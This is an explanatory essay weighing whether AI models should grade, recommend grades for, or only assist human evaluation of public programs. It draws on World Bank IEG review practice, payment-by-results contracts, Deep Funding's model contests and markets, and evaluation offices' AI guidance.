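# Should AI Systems Grade Whether Public Programs Met Their Goals?

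## How public programs are graded now and what an AI grader would do

Governments, development banks and charitable foundations pay other organisations to run programs such as job training or rural clinics. After a program ends, the funder usually wants it graded on whether it did what its backers promised. Today the grader is mostly a person at a desk, reading an account that the program's own staff wrote. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now read the same account and return a grade within minutes. Some people want models to do the grading, some want them only to help the human evaluator, and others would keep them out of the judgement altogether.

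Funders grade finished programs for accountability (did the money do what it was meant to do?) and for learning (what works, and where?). The Independent Evaluation Group's *Overall framework* gives both purposes. It is a short statement of method from the office that evaluates the World Bank's work and reports to the Bank's board. The consequences of a grade depend on the funder. A foundation may use it to decide whether to renew a grant, and a ministry that pays by results uses it to decide whether to pay. Where the funder publishes its grades, a poor one can count against the organisation the next time it applies for funding. The people who design the next program also look at which earlier ones did well, so a wrong grade can lead them to copy a bad design or pass over a good one long after the money has been spent.

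In a hypothetical grant, a public funder pays a training organisation, the grantee, to prepare unemployed people for jobs. The program enrols 500 people, and the grant agreement sets a goal of having 60% of them, or 300 people, in work six months later. At the end, the grantee submits a completion report, its own written account of what it achieved, which claims 66%. A grader then has to decide whether the grant met its goal.

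### Outputs, outcomes and impact

Evaluators sort results along a chain. *Outputs outcomes and impact* (2024), a guide from INTRAC, a British charity that trains civil society groups, describes one version, in which a program uses inputs such as money and staff time to carry out activities. The activities deliver products and services, called outputs. The outputs start to bring about changes, called outcomes, which eventually contribute to an impact. In the job-training grant, the 500 enrolments are an output, though a stricter funder would count only the people who finished the course. The share in work six months later is an outcome.

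Development banks use the word "impact" in different ways. The Evaluation Cooperation Group, which is made up of the banks' evaluation offices, lists the meanings in *A Note on "Impact" and "Impact Evaluation" in the Public Sector GPS*: any long-term effect, the last link in the chain of results, broad national goals, and the results that the program itself caused. The group found the word so confusing that it dropped it from its standards. The most useful meaning for judging a program is the causal one, in which impact is the part of the outcome that would not have happened without the program.

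$$\text{impact} = \text{share in work with the program} - \text{share who would have been in work without it}$$

A grantee can try to count the participants who are in work, but nobody can count those who would have found a job anyway. Evaluators estimate that number, called the counterfactual, ideally by following similar people who did not get a place on the course. The goal in the grant agreement covers only how many participants are in work, so a grader could correctly conclude that a program met its goal but made hardly any difference, or that it missed its goal in a collapsing job market but helped a great deal.

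### How the World Bank rates a finished project

The World Bank, which finances projects in developing countries, has one of the more elaborate procedures for grading them. When a project closes, the Bank's project team writes an Implementation Completion and Results Report. The team describes what changed during the project, what it achieved and what others might learn from it, and rates the project itself. The Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) then reviews every report. It completed 307 reviews in fiscal year 2025, according to its *IEG Annual Report 2025* (2025).

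In its manual for reviewers, the Independent Evaluation Group (2024) tells them to start by collecting the completion report, the legal agreement with the borrower, the appraisal document from before the project started, and the Bank's strategy for the country. IEG does not expect them to look for other evidence, so it describes the review as a validation of the Bank's self-evaluation rather than an independent evaluation of the project based on outside evidence.

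Next the reviewer identifies what the project promised. The reviewer must take the wording from the legal agreement, even if the completion report states the objective differently, because the completion report is what is under review. Many objectives combine several promises in one sentence, and the reviewer separates them. For instance, a farming project in Kyrgyzstan aimed to improve agriculture's incentives, productivity, profitability and sustainability "by means of" land reform, a seed industry, a market information system and more. The reviewer rates the four improvements and treats everything after "by means of" as activities and outputs that might have led to them.

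The reviewer then gives three subratings, each on a scale of negligible, modest, substantial and high. Relevance is whether the objectives fitted the country's strategy and problems. Efficiency is whether the costs were reasonable for the results. Efficacy, the subrating closest to the question about the job-training grant, is the extent to which the project achieved its objectives. As a rule of thumb, IEG requires enough evidence of outcomes, outcomes that are large enough, and a plausible case that the project produced them before a reviewer rates efficacy high or substantial. The completion report has to supply the proof, so a project can miss those ratings because evidence is missing as well as because results were poor.

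The third condition can reverse the rating that a headline figure suggests. If a project beat its target mainly because of outside events, IEG allows a rating of modest or even negligible. If the outcome got worse but would have worsened more without the project, the rating can be substantial or high. Few Bank projects include a randomised experiment that could settle such questions, so reviewers mostly rely on weaker evidence: the order of events, trends before and after, places the project did not reach, and outside forces such as weather or prices.

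Fixed rules combine the subratings into an overall outcome rating on a six-point scale, from highly unsatisfactory (1) to highly satisfactory (6). Efficacy carries the most weight, so a project with modest efficacy can be rated no higher than moderately unsatisfactory (3), however relevant and cheap it was.

Things get more complicated when a team changes its objectives or targets halfway. If the change made the project less ambitious, the reviewer normally rates the whole project separately against the old and the new version, and weights each rating by the share of the money that the Bank paid out while that version was in force. The manual works this through for a skills development project in Rwanda that revised its objectives twice:

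| Version of the objectives | Efficacy | Outcome rating | Share of money | Rating × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Modest | Moderately unsatisfactory (3) | 9.9% | 0.30 |
| After first revision | Substantial | Moderately satisfactory (4) | 70.2% | 2.81 |
| After second revision | High | Moderately satisfactory (4) | 19.9% | 0.79 |

The sum is 3.9, which rounds to 4, moderately satisfactory. If 70% of the money had gone out before the team revised anything, the same achievements would have averaged about 3.3 and rounded down to 3, moderately unsatisfactory. IEG intends timing to matter in this way, to reward teams that spot trouble early and discourage teams from lowering their targets late to match what they have achieved.

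Before finalising a draft, the reviewer interviews the project team's last leader without showing the draft or the proposed ratings. A senior evaluator then reads the same documents and challenges the draft, and a coordinator or manager checks it. The Bank's regional director then has ten business days to respond and may invite the borrower to comment. A response that only repeats the completion report should change nothing, but new and credible information can change the rating. The Independent Evaluation Group publishes the final review, and its stated limit for the whole process is 180 days after the completion report arrives.

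So several people review each project, but nearly all the evidence they review comes from the Bank's own side. The Bank's Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) used to send evaluators into the field for a minority of projects. According to its *FY27 Work Program and Budget and FY28-29 Indicative Plan*, these field-based assessments fell from 33 in fiscal 2022 to 6 in fiscal 2025, and IEG discontinued them in fiscal 2026. It has replaced them with evaluations that use field visits to study a cluster of related projects. IEG still does about 300 desk reviews a year, and it and the Bank planned to launch a new format in 2026 in which software fills in parts of the completion report from existing documents. IEG's *Results and Performance of the World Bank Group 2024* (2024) reports an average outcome rating of 4.3 out of 6 for fiscal 2023, but cautions that ratings are only proxies for the Bank's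 effectiveness.

### When the grade sets the payment

A World Bank rating comes after the money has been paid out. Under payment by results, the funder holds back some or all of the money until the results are in. The Government Outcomes Lab, a research centre at Oxford University, gives the example of a job-training contract that links payment to the proportion of trainees who find work and keep it for a minimum period. The two sides have to agree on whom the program serves, what counts as success, how and when to measure it, and the price of each success, which should be between what the outcome is worth to the funder and what it costs the provider to deliver. Ideally the funder pays only for outcomes that would not have happened anyway, and it lowers the price if it suspects that some trainees would have found work without help. Many contracts reduce the provider's risk by paying a fixed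 fee for early steps such as signing people up, and cap the total so that a very successful program does not exceed the budget. If the job-training grant worked this way, the difference between 60% and 66% would affect how much the funder paid, and whoever accepted the figure would in effect be approving the payment.

That gives the grantee a reason to care about the figure for its own sake. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. People then work on whatever moves the measure, and it becomes a weaker guide to what it stood for. The Bank's weighting rule for revised objectives guards against one version of this, in which people change the target instead of the project. Any grader that grantees can learn to predict, human or machine, encourages other versions.

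### What an AI grader does

An AI grader is a large language model that receives material about a program and returns a score or verdict against stated criteria. Researchers call the method LLM-as-a-judge. It does not require a specially trained model, since a general-purpose one will do the job if someone writes suitable instructions. He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Code to Courtroom*, review 42 studies that used such judges on software and write the method as a function:

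$$E(T, C, X, R) \to (Y, \mathcal{E}, F)$$

The inputs are on the left. $X$ is the item to judge, here the grantee's completion report. $C$ is the criteria. For a program, this would be a rubric, meaning the written criteria and scale for the grade, and IEG's definitions of negligible, modest, substantial and high efficacy would serve. $T$ is the type of judgement, such as "score this one report", and $R$ is an optional reference to compare the item with. The outputs are on the right. They are a result $Y$, such as "substantial"; an explanation $\mathcal{E}$; and, if the funder wants it, feedback $F$ on what the grantee could do better. A person can check the explanation against the documents, but it is also text generated by the model and may not describe how the model arrived at the score.

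Public programs differ most from software in the reference, $R$. For a coding task, $R$ can be a working program. For the job-training grant, it would be the true number of people in work after six months, and a funder who had that number would hardly need a grader. The grant agreement supplies the 60% target but not the actual result to compare with it.

The simplest method is to score one case at a time, which He and colleagues call point-wise evaluation. This matches IEG's practice of judging each project against its own objectives. A funder can instead show the model two completion reports and ask which program did better, or give it a whole batch to rank. Comparisons suit a foundation that has money to renew ten grants out of thirty. They are much less useful for deciding whether a program met its goal, because the better of two programs may still have failed. They are also awkward when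 the programs have little in common, such as a training scheme that just missed its target and a clinic that just met an easy one. The number of pairs also grows quickly. Three hundred reports make 44,850 pairs, though a funder could compare only a sample.

A model can also give different grades to the same report on different occasions. It usually picks each word partly at random from among the likely ones, so one run may end in "substantial" and the next in "modest". Evaluators call the consistency of repeated grades reliability. The standard remedy is to run the grader several times and average. Suppose each run gives

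$$\text{score} = \text{deserved grade} + \text{tilt} + \text{noise}$$

where the noise changes from run to run and the tilt does not. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.6 points on the six-point scale, the average of nine independent runs has a standard deviation of 0.6/√9, or 0.2. The runs that disagree are informative too, since a report that gets a 3 half the time and a 5 the other half probably deserves a human look. But a tilt, say half a point in favour of longer reports, is still half a point after nine runs or nine thousand. Averaging improves reliability and leaves validity, whether the grade measures what it is supposed to measure, where it was.

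The grader described so far reads only the documents it is given. An AI agent is a model with tools and some freedom to choose its next step. It can search the web, query a database, or open a spreadsheet and run calculations, then use what it finds to decide where to look next. A grader that only reads would take the 66% from the completion report and judge whether the surrounding text supports it. An agent could recalculate the figure from the grantee's list of participants, or look for news of an employer that opened or closed nearby. How much an agent can check depends mostly on what information it can access. Tax or payroll records could show who was in work, but a funder has to arrange lawful access to them, and a web search on a small training program may turn up little except the grantee's own publicity. A grader that only reads should still be compared with actual human reviewers,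 such as IEG's, who also work mainly from a fixed set of documents, plus an interview and whatever the Bank sends in reply to the draft.

### Assisting, recommending and deciding

How much a model's output affects the grade depends on whether the funder uses the model to assist, recommend, or decide. A model that assists might find every passage on employment in the grantee's report, flag a figure in the summary that differs from the one in an annex, and draft interview questions. A person still weighs the evidence and sets the grade. A model that recommends proposes a grade with reasons, and a person accepts or changes it. If the model decides, its grade takes effect, and people review it only on appeal or as part of a sample.

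One way to tell whether an AI is assisting, recommending or deciding is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. If the AI is assisting, the program gets no grade. If it is recommending, a proposal waits for a signature. If it is deciding, the grant lapses or the payment goes out.

The Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) has so far used AI mainly to assist its evaluators. It reports that it has built AI tools to find, label and summarise project documents and has begun to pilot AI in its reviews of completion reports. In *Quality first*, a spring 2026 blog post, IEG's director-general, Sabine Bernabè, and its head of evaluation methods, Estelle Raimondo, commit the group to keeping human judgement in its workflows. They warn that without careful work on the data, AI tools will give promotional material the same weight as well-checked evidence.

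A commitment of that kind clearly rules out letting the model decide, but it is less clear what it requires of someone who receives the model's recommendations. An official who has a week to sign three hundred proposed grades will probably change very few of them, even though a person will officially have made every decision.

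## The case for letting an AI system give the grade

Supporters of AI grading compare it with the review an ordinary grant gets now, which may be a quick look at the final report. They argue that a model is cheaper, more consistent, easier to predict and less compromised. Their case doesn't require models to be better judges than an experienced evaluator with months to spend and a travel budget, because few programs get such an evaluator.

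### Cost and coverage

Expert judgement is scarce as well as expensive. Even the World Bank has given up field visits to individual projects, and smaller funders have to persuade outside experts to help. Allan Niemerg faced this problem while building a voting tool for Deep Funding, an experiment in dividing money among open-source software projects. *Lessons from Building Verdict* reports that the tool's public launch brought in about 20 people who finished the task, even though Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, promoted it to a large following. The organisers got most of their data by messaging people they already knew, and the best of it by sitting down with an expert and going through the questions together.

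Using AI models is much easier than recruiting people. Niemerg had an AI agent search the code of 98 software projects to see whether they really used the other software they listed. It made 13,099 checks for $10 to $15, or about a tenth of a cent each. Grading a completion report requires more reading. Suppose the report and its annexes run to 60,000 words, or about 80,000 tokens, the word fragments AI companies charge for. At $5 per million tokens, the late-2025 price of one leading model, one reading would cost 40 cents. Reading each of 300 reports twenty times would cost $2,400, plus perhaps $150 for the written verdicts.

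At that price a funder can grade every grant, which helps with learning as well as accountability. A funder that evaluates 30 of its 300 grants, and picks the large or famous ones, can't say much about which designs worked in the other 270.

But reading the records is often the cheap part of an evaluation. In the job-training grant, the expensive part is finding 500 people six months later and checking who has a job. If nobody does that, an AI system can grade every program without the funder learning any more about what happened. So the cost argument is strongest for funders that already have good records but nobody to read them.

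### One rubric for everyone

Human graders also disagree with each other, sometimes a lot. *Deepfunding Jury Analysis* (2025), by a volunteer on the project, covers 611 judgements in which a juror chose the more important of two pieces of software. Two jurors choosing at random would agree 50% of the time. Actual jurors who judged the same pair agreed 63% of the time when the candidates were all core Ethereum projects, and 89% of the time in a more varied group.

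To get a feel for these figures, suppose that every pair has a right answer and that each juror independently finds it with probability $p$. Two jurors then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{agreement} = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Agreement of 63% implies that $p$ is about 0.75, and 89% implies about 0.94. The less deserving project would therefore win about one in four of the close calls. These estimates are rough because they come from only 60 pairs in the first group and 28 in the second.

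Jurors had even more trouble saying how much better one project was than another. Niemerg found that the median juror rated the better project five times as valuable as the other, while the weights that best fitted all the votes implied a typical ratio of only 1.8. One juror rated Solidity, a programming language, 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing programs in it. Once the organisers combined that vote with the others, Solidity came out with roughly a quarter of the funding. Nobody knows whether the juror intended this, because the voting tool didn't show how votes would affect funding.

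An AI grader can apply the same written instructions to the first report and the three hundredth. If it grades each report without seeing the others, a terrible report can't make the next one look good by comparison, and a grantee doesn't have to worry about being assigned a stricter evaluator than other grantees.

But a quirk in the model affects every grantee. When Niemerg asked models to imitate individual jurors, the models favored whichever project was listed first and fell back on round answers such as "5x". One model's biases wouldn't cancel out across a large set of grants, as those of thirty human graders partly would. To address this, Niemerg gave the model existing scores for the projects and told it to depart from them less than 10% of the time. This made the answers more consistent, but mostly because it left the model little to decide.

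### A grader that grantees can test in advance

Ozzie Gooen, who works on forecasting at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, came to AI grading through prediction markets, where people bet on future events. These markets work poorly for questions like "Will this project be a failure?" because someone has to judge the answer to settle the bets, and bettors end up guessing at that person's quirks.

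In June 2024 Gooen proposed that prediction market questions specify the AI process that will judge them. A market would ask whether a particular AI process, averaged over 20 runs, will consider project X a failure in 2026, rather than whether people generally will. The process includes the model, its instructions and any search tools and software it uses. Bettors could give it invented accounts of how the project went and see what it concluded, so the eventual verdict should rarely surprise them. Gooen also suggested running such a process alongside human judges on existing forecasting sites, and reviewing any judge who disagreed with it more often than its expected error rate would explain.

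A funder and grantee could do the same with the job-training grant by writing some imaginary completion reports before signing and running them through the grader. In one, 66% of participants are in work and payroll records confirm it. In another, the 66% comes from a phone survey that reached half of them. In a third, the figure is 58% and the town's largest employer has just closed. If the phone-survey report passes too easily, the funder can tighten the rubric. If the employer's closure doesn't affect the grade, the grantee can ask for a rule about outside events. They can settle these disagreements before either side knows whom the answers will favour. Few human evaluators would agree to grade thirty imaginary reports first, and the person who will grade the real one may not have been hired yet.

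The contract needs a rule for turning the 20 runs into a decision. Suppose the grant counts as a failure if more than half of the runs return "failure". If each run has a 90% chance of returning "failure", the grant will almost always be graded a failure. If the chance is 60%, there is about a 13% chance that most runs will return a different result and a 12% chance of a tie. A sensible contract would therefore send close results to a person.

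Gooen returned to the subject in *AI for Resolving Forecasting Questions* (January 2025), and has also argued for extending AI forecasting to evaluation, such as estimating a project's economic benefit. Gooen considers evaluation largely "forecasting with extra steps", although its answers are harder to settle and can upset people. By December 2025 Gooen was recommending that users vary the models, the wording and the simulated point of view, and study the spread of answers. This seems better than 20 identical runs, which show only how noisy one setup is. Gooen also warned that models trained on similar data make similar mistakes, so they can give nearly the same wrong answer. The institute announced in June 2026 that it was moving into maintenance mode.

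Other researchers have tested part of the idea. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 questions about future events and then settle them several months later, with an estimated accuracy of about 95%. Their company, FutureSearch, reports that agents struggled to prove that something had not happened, especially in obscure bureaucratic matters. This is worrying because a program grader has to notice when, for example, a clinic never opened. It is also usually easier to determine whether an event took place than whether a project failed.

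There are two objections to committing to a grader in advance. A grantee who can test the grader on imaginary reports can also test it on drafts of the real one, and keep rewriting until one passes. Fixing the grader also means that a three-year-old model will grade a three-year grant, if the company still offers it. A funder could run a downloadable model itself to keep it available, but would still have to explain why it wasn't using better ones.

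### A grader without a career

The people who know a program best usually have a reason to want it to succeed. World Bank teams, for example, propose the first rating of their own projects. A foundation officer who championed a grant may be reluctant to tell the board that it failed, and an outside consultant may hope for more work. An AI grader has no career or relationship with the grantee to protect, and repeated calls about a rating don't wear it down.

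The objection to the argument from independence is that somebody still chooses the model, writes the rubric and selects the documents. An office that wanted a good result could privately try six versions of the instructions and keep the one that produced the best grade. Publishing the whole setup before the reports arrive would prevent this, so that argument depends heavily on the argument for committing to the setup in advance. It also depends on the model itself having no bias, such as one towards well-known organisations.

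### Paying after the results are in

Retroactive funding makes a predictable grader more valuable, because payment depends almost entirely on the final grade. The funder promises to reward work that turns out to have been useful, then pays for results already achieved rather than for plans. This resembles payment by results, but it doesn't need a contract with a chosen provider, so a funder can reward people it had never heard of when the work began. Its appeal is that it's often easier to agree on what was useful than on what will be.

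The people doing the work need money before the reward arrives. Investors can provide it in return for a share of the reward, as they do in social impact bonds, but they have to guess how the grader will judge the project. Suppose a government promises $1 million for a successful project. An investor thinks the project has a 75% chance of succeeding, and that the grader would recognise a success 80% of the time. If the grader never rewards a failure, the promise is worth 0.75 × 0.80 × $1 million, or $600,000, before the investor allows for risk and delay. With a grader that recognised success 95% of the time, it would be worth about $710,000. The better grader therefore brings in more money at the start for the same promised reward.

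Some funders of open-source software already pay retroactively. Gitcoin, which runs funding rounds for such software, ended one round with retroactive rewards in March 2026, according to *GG24 Public Goods Tooling Development Round*. Optimism, a blockchain network, has held several retroactive rounds. *Deep Funding (AI-PGF)* (2026), Gitcoin's guide to AI-based funding, reports that Optimism has explored using AI to help with evaluation and moved to voting on metrics in its fourth round.

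### Deep Funding

Deep Funding goes further, in that models help to decide who gets the money. Buterin proposed it as a way to pay for the software that Ethereum relies on, much of which people give away for free. A blockchain project may depend on hundreds of smaller pieces of code, and no committee has time to judge them all. The original version worked like this:

1. The organisers draw a graph of which software depends on which. Ethereum sits at the top, its core projects come next, and the code libraries that those projects use come below them. Gitcoin puts the first graph at about 40,000 links.
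2. Anyone may enter a model that gives each link a weight, meaning the share of credit for one project that belongs to another. The shares below any one project add up to 1.
3. Human jurors judge a small sample of pairs. They say which of two projects matters more, and by how many times.
4. The organisers score each model by how closely its weights match the jurors' answers.
5. The best model, or a blend of the best, sets the weights for the entire graph. Those weights divide the money, and the builders of the best models win prizes.

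In *Distilled Human Judgment*, the programme lead at the Ethereum Foundation compares this to a teacher who has 1,000 assignments but time to mark only 100. Several models mark all 1,000, and the teacher adopts the marks of the model that came closest to the teacher's own on those 100. The models' builders don't know which assignments the teacher marked, so they have to try to get all of them right.

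The scoring uses ratios. If a juror thinks project A matters $r$ times as much as project B, and a model gives them weights $w_A$ and $w_B$, then

$$\text{error} = \left(\log_2 \frac{w_A}{w_B} - \log_2 r\right)^2$$

Suppose the juror's ratio is 4 and the model gives A 10% and B 5%, a ratio of 2. The error is (1 − 2)², or 1. A model that gave A 20% and B 5% would have no error on that pair. The formula doesn't include what the software achieved, so a model wins by predicting the jury's judgments.

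Buterin gave $250,000 for the first contest. Gitcoin says $170,000 was for software projects, $40,000 for the best model and $40,000 for entries that made their code public. *Distilled Human Judgment* gives the same figure for projects but $30,000 for model builders. It describes a graph of about 4,300 pieces of software, with 50 to 70 jurors. In a related challenge, 11 models predicted how an earlier Gitcoin round would divide $1.5 million, as Live Bitcoin News reported in *Vitalik Backs Gitcoin Deep Funding After GG23 Challenge Win*.

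A smaller trial followed in late 2025. In *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, its organisers describe about 700 expert comparisons covering 45 projects, and 30 entries in the modelling contest. They used the winning model's weights to divide funds among the projects. (The same update calls the following round the first to distribute money this way, so it's unclear how much the trial paid out.)

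That following round had $350,000 to give away, and the trial's winning model helped decide who could take part. It picked 80 of 201 new candidates, turning away the other 121 before any juror compared them. The organisers then removed 27 of the 80 for reasons such as inactivity and added 44 projects from the trial, plus Deep Funding's own software, for a total of 98. Elsewhere in the same funding season, Gitcoin kept people in charge. *GG24 Solutions Development Grants Retrospective* (LuukDAO, 2025) describes a program of up to $155,000 for 19 projects in which human evaluators could draw on AI-assisted analysis.

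### Why Deep Funding moved to a market

For the $350,000 round, the organisers also replaced the contest with a prediction market to set each project's share. Under the old rules, a builder could enter many different models and collect a prize for whichever happened to be right. Every entrant also had to weight the whole graph, including software they knew nothing about. Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta argue in *Deep Funding* that a market fixes both problems, because traders risk their own money and can choose to bet only where they have an opinion. They also expected a market to need less work from the organisers and to keep the weights up to date.

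In the market, traders buy and sell tokens that pay out according to the jury's eventual score. One set of prices divides the money among the main projects, and another estimates each project's originality score, the share of its value that comes from its own work. For example, a project with a 10% share of the $350,000 would be allocated $35,000. If its originality score were 80%, it would keep $28,000 and pass $7,000 on to the software it depends on. If the project tried to keep everything by bidding its originality score up to 100%, and the jury then settled on 80%, tokens bought for nearly a dollar would pay 80 cents, and the traders who had bet against the project would gain the difference.

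In the trial, traders put more than $10,000 into such a market. Of ten model builders who received a subsidy to trade, five made a profit and three made small losses. The organisers supplied about $44,000 so that traders would always have someone to trade with, and got back about $38,000. They regard the loss of about $6,000 as the price of the information.

The larger round had attracted only about $1,500 of trades by the time of the *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* update. The winning model from the trial had set the starting prices, and with so little trading the final shares could stay close to that one model's output. The organisers also acknowledge that the money they supply for trading has too much influence on the prices.

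The human judging in this round wasn't especially independent either. A committee of three decides which jurors' judgements count, and two of its members came from the Dev Tools Guild, a group whose own software was competing. The organisers call the committee a stopgap. Jurors also see an AI model's suggested answer beside each comparison. The suggestions help jurors who don't know the software, but they make the test harder to interpret, since a model can match the jury partly because a similar model influenced the jurors.

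This evidence supports AI grading of public programs only in part. It shows that funders can extend a few hundred human judgements to thousands of projects, and that at least one group was willing to base funding on the result. But several of the competing models don't read reports or apply a rubric. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, a forum thread where entrants explain their methods, i-anasop describes a simple statistical formula based on features such as a project's age, size and popularity. The entrant had first tried ranking projects by how much other software depends on them, but that ranking had a slight negative rank correlation with the jury's (−0.13). The jury preferred Ethereum's main programs and specifications, which little else is built on. i-anasop therefore dropped the measure, which made sense for winning the contest whether or not the jury was right about what matters.

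The market's designers also see a danger in the predictability that Gooen wants. Yeung and colleagues reason that well-informed traders who know the jury's bias will push a project's price to $w + b$, where $w$ is the project's true share and $b$ is the jury's average bias. If traders can't find out the bias, the price should settle near $w$, so the designers suggest choosing jurors late or hiding their identities. A published AI grader makes its bias easy to discover, since anyone can run a thousand invented cases through it. Investors and honest grantees benefit from knowing how the grader will judge, but a grantee who only wants to pass can use that knowledge to write what the grader's bias favors.

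## The case for AI as an assistant to human evaluators

Grantees gain less from tailoring their reports to a model's biases if the model doesn't set the grade. Many evaluation bodies want models to find, sort and summarise evidence, and a named person to judge it. The UK Evaluation Society's *AI in Evaluation* lists human control as one of its four principles. CGIAR, a network of agricultural research centres, tells evaluators to "stay in the driver's seat". The American Institutes for Research's draft *Principles for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Education Research* (2026) treats AI as a tool or assistant and leaves leadership and accountability with people.

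The best argument for this division of labour is that some of a model's work is much easier to check than the rest. For the job-training grant, a model could list every passage about employment in the completion report, with page numbers. An evaluator can confirm a passage in a minute. But checking a verdict of "substantial" means reading the evidence and weighing it, which is most of the work of grading.

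Evaluators also know things that the documents may leave out. CGIAR describes a test in which researchers asked language models questions from women farmers in India. Some answers sounded helpful but repeated stereotypes and ignored the limits on what the women could do. An evaluator who knows the region might catch these problems, which other readers might miss because the answers are well written.

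Evaluation offices also need the help. OECD Development Matters' *AI for development evaluation* (2025) cites a projected fall in development aid of 9 to 17% in 2025, after a 9% fall in 2024, while donors still have to show value for money. The Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) expects to review 315 World Bank completion reports in fiscal 2027, up from 220 in fiscal 2021. It also expects its reviews of investments by the Bank's private-sector arm to rise from about 80 a year to about 300 by fiscal 2028. To cover the cost, it planned to cut its major evaluations from 14 to 13. Time a model saves on sorting documents could go into major evaluations.

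### What the World Bank and IFAD recommend

The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) started experimenting with large language models in spring 2023. It later wrote up the lessons with the evaluation office of the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a United Nations agency that finances farming projects in poor areas. Their paper, *Balancing Innovation and Rigor* (2025), covers four experiments in sorting texts into categories, summarising them, extracting information and combining findings from several documents.

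To test sorting, the two offices compare the model's labels with labels that people gave the same texts. Two of the measures they use are recall and precision. For a search of research papers, these are

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{relevant papers found}}{\text{all relevant papers}} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{relevant papers found}}{\text{all papers picked}}$$

The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) suggests, in a blog post about its guidance *Balancing innovation and rigor*, that a recall of 0.75 and a precision of 0.60 may be enough for the first stage of a literature search. If 80 of 1,000 papers are relevant, a model with those scores picks 100 papers, 60 of them relevant, and misses the other 20 relevant ones. The evaluators read 100 papers instead of 1,000, which may well be worth the loss if the missed papers mostly repeat what the others found.

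The same scores would be far too low for grading. If 80 of 1,000 finished projects had missed their targets, the model would pass 20 of those 80 and fail 40 projects that had succeeded. IEG says it would need higher scores before using a model to judge whether a set of activities had met its targets, so its guidance doesn't rule out that use.

Accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, would hide the problem. The model in the example gets 94% of the labels right, but a model that picked no papers would get 92%, because most of the papers are irrelevant. The offices therefore also use balanced accuracy, which averages the success rate on relevant papers with the success rate on irrelevant ones. The first model's balanced accuracy is about 0.85, and the second's is 0.5.

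There is often no single correct summary to compare against, so the offices ask whether a summary is consistent with its source (faithfulness), covers what matters most (relevance), and reads well as a whole (coherence). They report that the models sorted texts quite well and scored highly on summarising and combining findings. However, the models still had trouble with completeness and relevance when extracting information or combining texts.

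An incomplete summary is particularly dangerous for an evaluator who relies on it. The evaluator can catch an invented figure by looking for it in the source, but an omission leaves nothing in the summary to check. Suppose an annex to the job-training report says that the figure of 66% in work comes from a phone survey that reached only half the participants. If the model's summary leaves that out, the evaluator might accept the figure in good faith, and the model would then have affected the grade without proposing one.

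The two offices recommend a fairly slow procedure for catching such problems. A team first breaks its task into small steps, decides which of them a model could improve, and agrees on staff, technology, a timetable and what would count as success. It then splits a representative sample of documents into one part for developing its instructions to the model and another for testing them. It asks the model to justify its answers, compares the answers with people's, and revises the instructions until they work. Testing on fresh documents matters because instructions revised to fit thirty reports will usually look better on those reports than on new ones.

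The test also needs to be large enough to give a precise estimate. If the test documents include 20 relevant ones and the model finds 15, its measured recall is 0.75, but its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9. Failed projects may be uncommon, so a funder could need hundreds of graded reports to measure how well a model spots them.

### What evaluators use models for

IEG used machine learning before it used chatbots. *Exploring the Potential of Generative Models for Evaluative Tasks* (Raimondo and Anuj, 2023) describes several years of work with discriminative AI, which sorts text or images but doesn't generate new ones. For one annual report on the Bank's performance, IEG used these methods to look for factors behind success and failure.

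In *Advanced Content Analysis*, Franzen, Quang and colleagues tried three ways to speed up the evaluation of complicated programs. In supervised machine learning, people label examples and the software learns to label the rest. Unsupervised learning groups similar material without being given the categories, and might find patterns nobody was looking for. A knowledge graph stores information as a network of linked facts. The team wanted to know whether a graph could arrange project data into a theory of change, an account of how activities should lead to results, and help determine what the program had contributed. With supervised learning, people still choose the categories and decide what the counts mean. Using a knowledge graph this way comes much closer to grading, because IEG's efficacy rating depends partly on what the project caused.

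The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) currently uses AI tools mostly for preparatory work. Its portfolio identifier, iπ, reads project documents and gives reasons for including each project in an evaluation of, say, rural electricity, or leaving it out. Staff check the selection. IEG's *AI in Action* describes a similar process for sorting more than 1,000 project documents by the kind of help each project provided. The evaluators develop the categories, have a model apply them, compare the results with human labels and keep correcting the process. IEG chooses not to use AI for some sensitive work, such as analysing interviews with vulnerable people.

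Other organisations use models to prepare evidence that nobody could otherwise afford to collect or read. 3ie, which funds and carries out evaluations of development programs, gives the example of hundreds of thousands of handwritten school records in languages other than English. A model combined with text-recognition software can turn them into data on how outcomes changed over time. Evaluators still have to design the study and decide whether the program caused the change. This seems to be one of the best uses of an AI assistant, because it gives evaluators better evidence than the grantee's own account.

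The Millennium Challenge Corporation, a United States aid agency, has tried AI on interviews. gLOCAL Evaluation Week's *Pilot to Practice* (2026) describes pilots that used AI to remove identifying details, transcribe and translate recordings, and label what people said by theme. For removing identifying details, the team tested many versions of its instructions to ChatGPT and gave it examples. The presenters pair AI with human review and distinguish low-risk tasks from high-risk ones. Even a task that seems clerical, such as removing names, can be high-risk, because a missed name could expose someone who criticised a local official.

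The Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks how the Dutch government spends public money, has used AI on a question much closer to whether a program worked. Large energy users in the Netherlands must by law take every energy-saving measure that would pay for itself within five years. The government also offers grants for saving energy. If a grant pays for a measure the law already requires, it may achieve nothing extra, however much energy the company saves. The job-training grant raised the same counterfactual problem, but here the law provides a good clue about what would have happened without the money.

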